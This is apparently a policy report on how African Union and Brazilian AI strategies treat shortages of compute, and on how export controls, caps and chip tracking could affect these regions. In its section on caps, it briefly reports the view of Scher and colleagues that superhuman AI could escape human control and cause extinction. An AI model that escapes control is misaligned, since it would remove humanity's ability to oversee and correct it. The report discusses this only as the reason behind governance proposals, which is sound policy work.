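# Compute access in African and Latin American AI strategies, and what it means for limits on compute

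## What is compute, and what would it mean to limit it?

Compute is the processing capacity that companies, universities and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The African Union, Brazil and several other African and Latin American governments have published AI strategies in which they treat a shortage of compute as a barrier to development, and reliance on foreign chips and data centres as a risk. In recent years the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips. Researchers who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have drafted international agreements that would cap the compute anyone may use.

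These chips are accelerators, which carry out many calculations at the same time. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games. Engineers measure the work of building a model by counting the arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is one FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 127 years to do that many, so developers link thousands of chips and run them in parallel.

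Hardware speed is measured separately, in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposed international agreements, note that a rule can use either FLOP or FLOP/s. A limit in FLOP applies to a particular piece of work, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a group of machines regardless of what they are running.

Compute serves two purposes, training and inference. To train a model, a developer passes a very large body of data through a network and adjusts the network's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model for users, for instance to answer a question or transcribe a medical consultation. The same accelerators can usually do both, but a large training run needs many of them in close communication for weeks or months. Demand for inference grows with the number of users,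 and the work can be spread over many sites.

A clinic that uses someone else's model needs compute only for inference, which it can rent from abroad. A government that wants a model built on its own language and data, as Brazil does for Portuguese, also needs compute for training, though adapting an existing model takes far less than building one from scratch. How much a limit would hurt depends on whether it restricts training, inference or both. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, and people could keep using the AI they already have. Restricting the supply of chips reduces capacity for both training and inference.

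### From chip designer to cloud customer

Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, do most of the design work on accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). They rely on specialised software because a modern chip has billions of transistors. They mostly own no factories, an arrangement known as the fabless model, and send their designs to a separate manufacturer, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC's plants cost tens of billions of dollars and depend on know-how that competitors find hard to copy. To print the circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other companies supply fast memory, package the parts, build them into servers and install the servers in data centres.

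The last link in the chain is the cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. The largest providers now also design accelerators for their own services, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Alibaba and Huawei in China, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A cloud provider may also train models and distribute applications, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Such a provider often competes with the start-ups that rent from it.

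Only a few firms control each step of the supply chain. The market shares in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in that chain. The entries for lithography and memory follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the ownership figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

| Step | Who holds it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms | 74% |
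| AI accelerators | Nvidia | About 86% |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 92% |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Sole maker |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The only three makers |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% |
| Cloud infrastructure of all kinds | Three firms | 63% |

The ownership figure covers only the chips that Epoch AI can track, and it records who owns a chip rather than where it is. An accelerator that Microsoft ran in São Paulo would count as Microsoft's. The owner of a chip may also be different from its user. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A Brazilian university or a Kenyan start-up that rents compute is formally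 in the same position as OpenAI, but has much less bargaining power.

None of the companies in the table is African or Latin American. Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation acknowledges an "external technological dependence for specialized AI hardware" in *AI for the Good of All* (2025), the English text of the national plan, even though Brazil starts from a stronger base than most countries in either region.

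### Four kinds of limit

The same concentration attracts people who want to regulate AI. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to hand over, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model and send it abroad in minutes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that large clusters of chips are conspicuous because they draw so much power, that officials can count the chips and measure what they do, and that a handful of companies control production. A government that can influence those companies can therefore influence who builds which AI systems.

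In this report, a compute-limiting regime means any binding arrangement that caps, licenses or sets conditions on states' and firms' chips, data centres or training runs. There are four main kinds, and most serious proposals combine several.

Export controls are the most familiar limit on compute. A supplier state requires a licence to export certain chips, or caps how many can be exported. The rule binds exporters under that state's jurisdiction, so buyers in Nairobi or Santiago have no say in it, even though their purchases may be refused or delayed. The usual reason is national security, particularly keeping advanced computing out of a rival's armed forces. Some safety proposals would use export controls for another purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under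 which only countries that complied with international safeguards could import state-of-the-art chips.

A reporting duty leaves the activity legal but requires developers of the largest models, and sometimes the data centres that host them, to inform a public authority when their work uses more compute than a set threshold. The main reason is safety, since a regulator cannot assess a system it doesn't know about. The duty becomes a limit only if the authority can also refuse permission, as it could under the pre-approval of large training runs that the same 2025 proposal expects in national law.

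Caps are the strictest limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what they estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1. It would also forbid clusters of chips worth more than roughly $500,000 outside monitored facilities. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply these rules to every country, because if only cautious countries paused, others would take the lead. Scher and colleagues propose these limits because they believe that AI far more capable than humans could escape control and cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

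Under registration and tracking, manufacturers would record each new accelerator as it left the factory, and owners would declare where it was installed and report any transfer. These duties would apply to chip makers, traders and data centres wherever they were. The purpose is to let parties to a safety agreement verify one another's declarations, but tracking also helps supplier states combat smuggling. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, five include reports on compute use and three include export controls on AI chips.

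Of these proposals, export controls are already in force, while international agreements remain ideas or at best early negotiations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Such agreements depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough for a treaty, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

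Thresholds may also change. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more actors will then be able to break an agreement. Negotiators might have to lower a limit to keep it effective, even if it seemed far above any compute in Africa or Latin America when they set it.

### What a strategy commits a government to

The African Union counted sixty-seven countries that produced national AI strategies between 2017 and 2023. A national strategy sets out what a government wants to achieve and which ministries should work on it. It is seldom a law, it creates no penalties, and parliament often hasn't approved the money for it.

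The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Continental Strategy for short, imposes no obligations, so it could start at once. The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July 2024, for the years 2025 to 2030. Member states are responsible for what the Union calls "domesticating" it, which means writing and carrying out strategies of their own. The Union undertakes to mobilise financing from members and partners, but gives no budget. An African Union treaty, by contrast, is binding and can take years to enter into force. The Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which the Union adopted in 2014, entered into force only in June 2023.

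Brazil's plan, the *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (PBIA), dates from the same month. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had asked for it in March 2024 and received it on 30 July, according to *Governo mira a independência tecnológica com o Plano Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*, a notice from Serpro, the federal data-processing company. The ministry published the final text in mid-2025. The plan covers 2024 to 2028 and puts its cost at R$23.03 billion, which makes it look much firmer than its African counterpart.

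It is firmer, though by less than the total suggests. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation by Valadares, the ministry's director for digital technologies, breaks the total down by source. A footnote marks the R$2.90 billion due from the ordinary federal budget as a projection, pending confirmation in each year's budget. The Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation from December 2025, concluded that national AI policy still rested on administrative acts that rank below statute. PL 2338, the bill meant to give the policy a basis in law, had passed the Senate a year earlier and was waiting in the lower house. The evaluation also found no published table showing, year by year, which budget lines belonged to the policy and how much the government had authorised and spent on each.

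So a strategy is decent evidence of what officials want and are willing to defend in public, but poor evidence of what they will fund. It is even worse evidence of what agreement they would sign on a subject they had not been thinking about.

### The puzzle

The African Union lists the lack of computers powerful enough to train large models among the continent's main barriers. Brazil's ministry considers its current machines too weak for this and wants a national network of supercomputers. A proposal to stop everyone from training large models, and to inspect all but the smallest clusters, therefore looks like a demand that latecomers give up a capability they never had. Its supporters would answer that an uncontrolled superintelligence would also harm countries that had no part in building it.

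Neither government had such a regime in mind. The draft by Scher and colleagues appeared in November 2025, sixteen months after both documents. Academics were already discussing how to regulate AI through compute in early 2024, but the two governments were concerned with development, skills, data and investment. The Continental Strategy does recommend that the African Union Commission lead the continent's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but it doesn't say what Africa should argue there. According to the African Union's account of the ministerial meeting before the strategy was adopted, a minister named Moorosi asked the world to consider Africa's needs when it addresses the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

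Brazil's ministry comes closer to discussing limits. It wants the country to reduce its dependence on foreign technology and to take precautions against "potential technological curtailment measures". The phrase appears in a passage on national sovereignty, so it probably refers to a foreign supplier or government cutting Brazil off. The passage leaves open whether a limit that also applied to the United States and China would count as curtailment.

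## How short of compute are Africa and Latin America?

No complete count of accelerators exists for either region. Companies rarely publish what they own, and a chip that a researcher in Accra rents may be in Frankfurt. Researchers therefore rely on public information, such as the services that cloud providers advertise and the machines that owners enter in rankings. Each count leaves out different things, but all of them show very little compute in both regions. Latin America has considerably more than Africa, and most of its visible compute is in Brazil.

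### What researchers have counted

A cloud region is a group of large, linked data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. A team at the Oxford Internet Institute counts the regions where customers can rent accelerators. *The geography of AI compute* describes how the researchers check the public websites and customer menus of nine providers, which together take over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, and record which chips each region offers. In 2025 they found 225 regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one, so by this count Chile and Egypt had none. Mexico is not in South America, so this finding doesn't show whether it had any.

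The count includes a region however many chips it has, and it omits universities, companies' private machines and small local providers. The type of chip also matters. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins had earlier separated countries whose clouds offer chips suited to training (the compute North) from those with chips suited only to inference (the compute South), and called the rest of the world a compute desert. In *Take the Train*, a survey of African AI infrastructure, Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026) place southern Africa in the compute South and most of the continent in the desert. They add that the newest GPUs are scarce, and possibly absent, in South Africa's data centres. A South African start-up can run a model on chips in the country, but may have to use chips overseas to train a large one.

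Epoch AI, which measured performance instead of locations, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. That leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so the combined share of Africa and Latin America must be well below a tenth. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI's database, since retired, covered only 10–20% of existing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware. It also found that the performance of leading systems was doubling every nine months, so a country that buys nothing for eighteen months falls behind them by a further factor of four.

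TOP500 (2026) ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers whose owners submit a result on Linpack, a test of how quickly a machine solves a large set of equations. In June 2026, Toubkal, in Morocco, ranked 410th, and Harpia, owned by the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, ranked 37th. The table also includes Santos Dumont, at Brazil's national scientific computing laboratory, and two more Petrobras machines. Their figures are from TOP500's page on the laboratory and its *Petróleo Brasileiro S.A* page, and those for Lengau are from Manouan and colleagues.

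| Machine | Owner | Installed | Speed (petaflop/s) | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpia | Petrobras, Brazil | 2025 | 75.20 | Nvidia H100 |
| Santos Dumont | National laboratory, Brazil | 2024 | 14.29 | Nvidia GH200 |
| Gaia | Petrobras, Brazil | 2023 | 6.97 | Nvidia A100 |
| Gemini | Petrobras, Brazil | 2023 | 3.86 | Nvidia A100 |
| Fênix | Petrobras, Brazil | 2019 | 3.16 | Nvidia V100 |
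| Toubkal | Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, Morocco | 2020 | 3.16 | None listed |
| Lengau | Centre for High Performance Computing, South Africa | 2016 | 1.03 | Nvidia V100 |

A petaflop/s is a thousand trillion operations a second. Only Harpia is fast enough for the top hundred, which required 21.85 petaflop/s in June, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). TOP500 puts LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads its November 2026 list, at 2,198 petaflop/s. That is 29 times Harpia's speed and about 700 times Toubkal's.

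Compute is also concentrated within Brazil. Harpia, which belongs to an oil company, is about five times as fast as Santos Dumont, the academic machine, and universities can't use it unless the company shares it. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) lists ten machines in Brazil, one in Africa and none in Mexico, based on the November 2025 list. An AI agent compiled the report, and its human publisher did not re-check every figure.

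Linpack is a poor guide to AI performance because it uses 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly run on 16 bits or fewer, at which accelerators are far faster. Manouan and colleagues compare Toubkal's speed with the 72 to 144 petaflop/s of a DGX B200, an Nvidia server with eight chips, which would make one server at least twenty times as fast as Toubkal. But Nvidia's figure is for low-precision arithmetic. In TOP500's June list, a whole cluster of DGX B200 servers at the Tokyo University of Technology reaches 3.32 petaflop/s on Linpack, barely more than Toubkal. There is still a real gap for AI work, because the version of Toubkal on the list has no GPUs. Toubkal's university has added about 32, in 2022 and 2025.

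Manouan and colleagues count up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries. Most have no accelerators and do traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. Many of the GPUs are old. Lengau has 36 V100s and Senegal's Taouey has 48, while Côte d'Ivoire's machine uses the older K80. Some standard techniques for running language models efficiently need newer chips, so counting machines overstates how useful this equipment is.

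### Four statistics that policy documents repeat

The African Union's Continental Strategy puts Africa's share of the world's large data centres at 1.8%. Its source, the online directory Data Center Map, listed 5,364 of them in 127 countries in 2023, which makes about 97 in Africa. A small facility that rents space to banks counts the same as one that holds 200,000 accelerators, so the figure shows how developed Africa's data-centre industry is but very little about its AI compute. Africa's share of the world's AI compute is probably lower, given how much is in the United States and China. The strategy compares the 1.8% with Africa's 15% of world population, but the 1.5 billion people it mentions elsewhere are closer to 18%.

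Counting servers would measure capacity better, though it would still mix AI servers with ordinary ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) puts 60% of installed servers in Europe and North America, which have 17% of the world's people.

The African Union also estimates that about 10% of Africa's demand for data centres is being met. It gives no source, year or definition of demand, so readers cannot check the figure. It may mean that African facilities handle a tenth of the continent's data and foreign ones handle the rest, in which case most of the demand is being met abroad. Or the unmet 90% could include customers who would buy only at lower prices than providers now offer. The figure also comes from a passage about storage, and it does not show how short Africa is of AI compute.

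The third claim is that in 2023 all the world's supercomputers were in 30 countries. The African Union again cites no source. The most likely origin is a version of the TOP500 list. According to Techopedia, the list covered 35 countries around that time, 29 of which had more than one machine. If so, the claim covers only the 500 fastest of the machines that owners chose to enter. Toubkal was among them, so Africa was on the list, and Manouan and colleagues find supercomputers in ten other African countries.

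Tsado and Lee (2024) claim that only 5% of Africa's AI practitioners have the compute they need. Their article, *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, was a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), though Manouan and colleagues credit the claim to the UNDP itself. It drew on usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that runs AI competitions. About 1% had GPUs in their offices. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, most of them with no more than about $1,000 a month to spend. The rest worked on laptops without GPUs or on Google Colab, which offers free GPUs for limited periods.

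Tsado and Lee therefore inferred what people lacked from what they used. A student who enters competitions for practice may need no more than Colab, and Zindi's members are not a random sample of African practitioners. But many of the 4% who pay can afford only a couple of hours a day, so the share with enough compute may be below even 5%. Both founders also have a stake in the answer, since Lee runs Zindi and Tsado's organisation, Alliance4ai, works on plans to install GPU clusters in Africa. The post is decent evidence that few African data scientists pay for GPUs, but weak evidence of how many need to.

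### Price, electricity, bandwidth and law

Compute costs about the same everywhere, so it is harder to afford where incomes are lower. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from GSMA, the association of mobile operators, puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per head is around $2,000, so that GPU costs about $1,500 and is presumably a gaming card. Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for up to $40,000, about twenty times Kenya's GDP per head. Cloud providers mostly charge in dollars, so local prices rise when the Nigerian naira or the Ghanaian cedi falls.

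Some people who could afford cloud computing have no way to pay for it. Only 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, according to a World Bank survey cited by Manouan and colleagues, and few cloud platforms accept mobile money. Latin America's larger economies are better off. The World Bank estimates that upper-middle-income countries, which include Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, bought 14% of American cloud exports in 2023, while high-income countries bought 84%.

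Electricity is mainly an obstacle to hosting machines, since a researcher who rents a GPU in Europe needs only enough power at home for a laptop and an internet connection. Fewer than half of Africans have a reliable grid connection, and the African Union notes that generators and battery systems are often the main supply. Toubkal draws about 0.75 megawatts and Harpia about 2. Many grids could supply that much if they were steady, but Colossus needs 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use.

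That connection is often slow. Manouan and colleagues cite median round trips of 74 to 84 milliseconds from Africa to Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. The delay can disrupt a live voice service, but it hardly affects a training job that runs overnight. For training, the difficulty is moving a large dataset, and the African Union reports that universities lack the bandwidth to use computers abroad properly.

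Legal barriers can stop a project even if it has money, power and a fast connection. Some African governments require certain data to stay in the country. A hospital under such a rule cannot send patient records to a GPU in Ireland, and its own country may have no GPUs to rent. High import taxes in countries such as Ethiopia make local hardware more expensive, and American export controls can block a purchase.

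### What one project costs

Suppose a university team wants to adapt an open model with 32 billion weights to a local language. It has 100 million tokens of text, or word fragments, which is roughly several hundred books. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so three passes over the text need

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) × 3 ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

An A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, performs perhaps 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The job therefore takes 160 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on a server with eight A100s.

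Rental prices vary widely between providers and change often, so this estimate assumes $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the run at $320. Few teams get it right the first time, and ten attempts would cost $3,200, about nineteen months of GDP per head in Kenya. In Brazil, federal agencies set the monthly doctoral stipend at R$3,100 (roughly $600) in 2023, so ten attempts would cost more than five months of a student's stipend.

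Tsado and Lee imply a higher price. They allow $5,000 a month for five hours a day on an A100, which is $33 an hour. That is implausibly high for one chip but reasonable for an eight-chip server, and at that rate the ten attempts would cost about $6,700. However, a team can cut the bill by training only a small set of added weights instead of the model's own.

So a laboratory with a modest grant can adapt a model, but a student paying out of pocket probably can't. Training DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70,000 times as much computation as the single run above. At the same speed and price, it would cost around $22 million, excluding salaries, data and failed attempts.

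### Is compute the scarcest thing?

Many people who work on African AI think the continent is short of compute. *AI in Africa* (University of Cape Town, 2025) calls computing power "the defining chokepoint". In October 2026 the UNDP and GSMA signed a partnership whose stated priority is access to compute (Whitehead, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*, 2026).

The African Union is less sure, and in the same strategy it identifies limited awareness of AI among the workforce as the biggest barrier to adoption. It also lists missing data and a shortage of developers. Manouan and colleagues want much more compute, but they describe the lack of data-centre engineers, cloud specialists and science teachers as a critical constraint on using the infrastructure Africa already has. They cite an index of AI talent by Qhala, a Nairobi company, in which regional averages range from 19.4 out of 100 in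 Central Africa to 38.2 in North Africa.

Measured demand is also small. A UNDP-led coalition has documented a need for 7 million GPU-hours to train models in Africa. If that is a year's demand, about 800 GPUs running continuously would meet it, and Colossus could supply it in 35 hours. Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans up to 12,000 GPUs across several countries, including South Africa and Egypt. Most of them would have to be used for inference, which the 7 million hours exclude, or by customers who have not appeared yet.

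The UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered 20 places to ventures with immediate compute needs and 100 to ventures with "limited readiness". These quotas show only what the organisers expected to find. The World Bank says that compute is easy to trade across borders and that governments should weigh the costs before they promote data centres at home. Researchers in a country with too few machines can therefore still get enough compute from abroad, provided they can pay and the law allows it.

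But the demand figures will understate need, because people don't plan projects around machines they have never been able to use. Skills also depend on hardware. Tsado and Lee argue that nobody learns to install and manage a cluster by spending credits on a foreign cloud. In some cases, compute was plainly what was missing. GalsenAI, a Senegalese group, had the people to build an open speech model for Wolof but relied on a start-up, Caytu, for the computing.

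Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from donated compute. According to Tsado and Lee, earlier American programmes failed to ensure that their cloud credits reached people who would use them, while leading researchers who received credits ran out within a few months. This is an informal observation from two advocates, but it fits the other evidence. Compute is probably the first constraint for a fairly small group that already has the skills and the data. The many firms, clinics and ministries that would mostly use models built elsewhere are probably held back first by a lack of staff, data and a dependable connection.

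## What does the African Union ask for?

The African Union wants much more computing power on the continent but commits to providing very little. Its Continental Strategy describes the shortage of machines quite specifically, then responds mostly with studies, forums and appeals for investment. The strategy's most detailed actions concern data. Other African and international bodies have made more concrete promises of compute, but most of those are still targets.

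The strategy has fifteen action areas. Compute comes under the sixth, which starts with datasets and only then turns to machines.

### Two different shortages

The African Union lists the lack of computers for training large models among the barriers to AI in section 1.4.4 of its strategy. In section 2.4.3.1, it adds that universities and research institutes in most African countries lack machines with advanced GPUs. Researchers could in principle use computers abroad through research and education networks, which connect universities across borders, but slow connections and data-sovereignty rules make this difficult. The African Union concludes that investing in compute and cloud computing is important.

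Adapting an existing model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a large one, but the African Union doesn't separate these two needs. It also sets no target for GPUs, capacity or spending. Its objective for 2030 is to have data centres and computing platforms available "for data storage and management", which doesn't mention training. A government could fit the strategy by buying one server for a university or by building a national supercomputer.

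The African Union also has reservations about large facilities. It counts AI's electricity use and the fresh water needed to cool data centres among the risks to a continent where some places are already short of water. It therefore wants new data centres to be green and governments to explore renewable power for them.

### From diagnosis to remedy

The table matches each shortage with the closest action or recommendation in the strategy.

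| Shortage | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Computers able to train large models | Analysis of computing-platform requirements |
| GPUs in universities | Funding and testbeds for researchers, with no amount given |
| Reliable data centres | Research on requirements, and forums to encourage investment |
| Bandwidth to reach computers abroad | Nothing specific |
| Legal freedom to send data to them | Data strategies covering localisation and cross-border transfers |
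| Investment by African companies | A toolkit, readiness assessments and awareness-raising |

Section 2.4.3.1 ends with four recommendations and five actions. Three of the recommendations and four of the actions are about data alone, such as shared data pools and exchanges between countries. The other recommendation is to analyse data centres, sensors and computing platforms, and the other action combines research on "data infrastructure requirements" with forums to encourage investment. No action involves buying, building or sharing a GPU cluster. The executive summary is more ambitious. Its sixth action area includes building high-performance computers, data centres and cloud services.

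The same gap appears in section 2.4.6.1, on cooperation within Africa. The African Union points out that countries can save money by sharing computing platforms, and that researchers need easier access to them. The actions it then lists are mostly workshops, meetings and an online platform for exchanging knowledge. Another listed action, financial support for joint research programmes, could in principle pay for GPU time.

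Part of the explanation may be that the African Union expects companies to do the building. Section 2.4.2.3 makes the private sector responsible for providing infrastructure and computing resources. The African Union also has an annual budget of only around US$600 million for all its work, so it is better placed to harmonise national rules than to run supercomputers.

Rules on cross-border data transfers affect access to compute. If a hospital in Malawi could lawfully send patient records to South Africa, it could use GPUs in Johannesburg. The African Union plans a regional instrument on these transfers, which might help some researchers more than a small machine in every capital would. The African Union doesn't make that argument itself.

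The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for governance frameworks, national strategies, staff training and fund-raising. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028. The African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, must also write a five-year implementation plan that allows for the differences between member states. If the Union has built no computers by the end of 2026, that alone does not put it behind schedule. But the schedule is slow for this technology. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the performance of leading AI supercomputers would grow about 25-fold between the strategy's adoption and the start of 2028.

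### Sovereignty and who pays

In section 2.4.5 the African Union argues that AI in Africa should depend mainly on investment by African governments and companies, to ensure "sovereign AI capabilities", a phrase it doesn't define. Sovereignty in this passage depends on who provides the money, so a data centre that an African pension fund paid for would qualify even if all its chips came from Nvidia. Elsewhere the African Union treats sovereignty more as a matter of control. One guiding principle is that African countries should be able to manage their own data and AI, and the list of risks includes foreign AI systems that undermine national sovereignty.

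The African Union admits that African private finance for AI is insignificant so far. The actions it lists in section 2.4.5 would produce assessments and advice, and none would raise money directly. To raise money, it proposes a financing strategy, two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030, and a regional fund that would pool development money with private and philanthropic contributions. These proposals are in section 2.4.6.2, on partnerships with the rest of the world, which also calls on development partners to help member states build compute.

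The two sections are compatible, because foreign money could start what African money later sustains. However, the African Union doesn't say how large the fund should be, how contributions should be divided between African and foreign sources, or by what date the African share should be the larger one. A government that relied on donors for the whole period to 2030 would go against the principle without missing any target.

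### Suppliers and export controls

The strategy does not mention export controls, Nvidia, TSMC or any other chip maker, or Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba or Huawei. The companies it does mention are the consultancies PwC and McKinsey, as sources of economic forecasts, and GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, in figures on African programmers' contributions. It mentions semiconductors once, to suggest chip design as a niche for African companies.

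Limits on compute were already topical in 2024, as the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips, mostly to China, since October 2022. The African Union's worries about foreign power are mainly about data and culture. It notes that a handful of companies, which it doesn't name, hold most of the data on Africans, and that English-language models spread the worldview of rich countries. Given these concerns, it makes sense that most of its proposed actions deal with data and local languages.

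The drafters may not have considered that a supplier could refuse to sell, or they may have preferred not to single out companies and governments whose money they hoped to attract. Nothing in the text favours one explanation over the other.

Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's minister for communications and technology, chaired the online meeting in June 2024 at which African ministers endorsed the strategy. According to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), she wanted Africa to argue for the capability to develop its own electronic technologies, and for "equitable access to these critical resources". She may have meant chips, or digital technology more broadly. The strategy that the Executive Council adopted a month later makes no such demand of the countries and companies that supply hardware.

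### Safety and large AI systems

Section 2.4.4.2, on safety and security, deals mostly with security. The African Union wants systems that keep intruders out and do not leak data, and it wants operators to find and contain any breach quickly. The threats it lists include fraud, illegal surveillance, fake media that damage elections, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

It also describes how AI could make war more likely. Suppose a government's system wrongly predicts an attack, and the government puts its forces on alert. Its neighbour sees this and does the same, which makes the original prediction look correct.

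The African Union plans an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence to analyse risks to digital networks, political systems and infrastructure, and an annual conference on AI safety and security. They would study and discuss risks, but the strategy gives them no authority over developers.

In section 2.4.1, the African Union goes further and proposes an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that intend to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. This is the closest the strategy comes to supervising AI development by the size of the system. But the African Union doesn't define "large-scale", in FLOP or any other unit, and doesn't say whether the board could refuse an application or why a laboratory in California or Beijing would apply.

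The African Union mentions existential risk in section 2.4.6.3, where it recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates. It pays more attention there to the practical obstacles to taking part: most meetings are in rich countries, travel is expensive, diplomats often lack the technical background, and the continent has lost specialists to institutions elsewhere. The African Union wants to train its negotiators, agree common positions before major events, host more of those events and use its seat in the G20, which would prepare it to take a position later.

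### The earlier roadmap

The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, circulated a more concrete plan five months before the strategy was adopted. This draft roadmap, dated February 2024, covers 2024 to 2033 and was written by a panel of experts that advises the Union on new technologies. According to a notice at the front, its conclusions do not necessarily represent the views of the agency or the member states.

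The panel recommends that by 2030 African countries establish green-powered high-performance computing centres for research and innovation. It suggests that data centres have their own energy supply so they don't have to rely on national grids. It also suggests tax breaks for businesses that use local data centres, and lower taxes on digital equipment.

AUDA-NEPAD reports experts' advice that data centres are impractical unless governments also deal with unreliable energy and ensure there are enough customers. The panel therefore wants governments to find out what banks, telecommunications companies and online retailers need before governments expand capacity. This is consistent with the documented demand for GPU time in Africa, which is still small.

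The panel also wants African countries to negotiate with Meta, the owner of Facebook, when it installs data centres and fibre connections around Africa, so that they get access to the facilities and the data. This would use Meta's need for sites and permits as leverage, and is a more specific bargaining idea than anything in the Continental Strategy.

In the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD proposes a grant fund of US$100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research in start-ups and universities. A second fund of US$200 million would buy shares in AI companies or lend to them, in amounts from US$500,000 to US$5 million.

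These sums would buy little compute. The research share of the grant fund is US$6 million a year. If researchers spent all of it on GPUs at $2 an hour, they could buy 3 million GPU-hours, less than half of the documented need of 7 million. In practice, much of the money would go to salaries and data. The recommendation on computing centres includes no cost, number of sites or locations.

The Continental Strategy that the Executive Council adopted is weaker on compute than the experts' draft. Staff from AUDA-NEPAD contributed to the strategy, but it leaves out the two funds and the 2030 date for computing centres. Member states may have been unwilling to agree to sums that they would have to help pay.

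### Money and machines since 2025

African governments proposed a US$60 billion fund in their Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, made in Kigali in April 2025. The money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources. The proposed total is about 100 times the African Union's annual budget and 200 times the two AUDA-NEPAD funds combined. It is a fundraising target, so it should not be added to pledged money.

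Only part of the money would go to compute. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025) lists compute as one of the declaration's six pillars, alongside investment, governance, talent, market and data. The UNDP puts Africa's gap in compute investment at US$30 billion, citing a report by the Africa Green Compute Coalition, which it leads with several partners. If that estimate is right, a fully funded Kigali programme could cover the gap with half its money.

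The coordinating bodies are easier to set up than the fund. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, convenes an Africa AI Council, and ministers met in Tangier in April 2026. Coordination is still difficult because governments have their own plans. UNDP's *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* lists as one lesson from the Kigali summit that each country must decide its own course in AI while contributing to a collective vision. Sharing computers also requires some governments to pay for machines in other countries.

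The largest programme with a detailed method is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank, the UNDP and partners launched in Nairobi in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes a plan to "orchestrate" US$1 billion a year for ten years. The bank and the UNDP would identify opportunities in each country, prepare projects for financing, and bring governments and investors together, but most of the capital would come from others.

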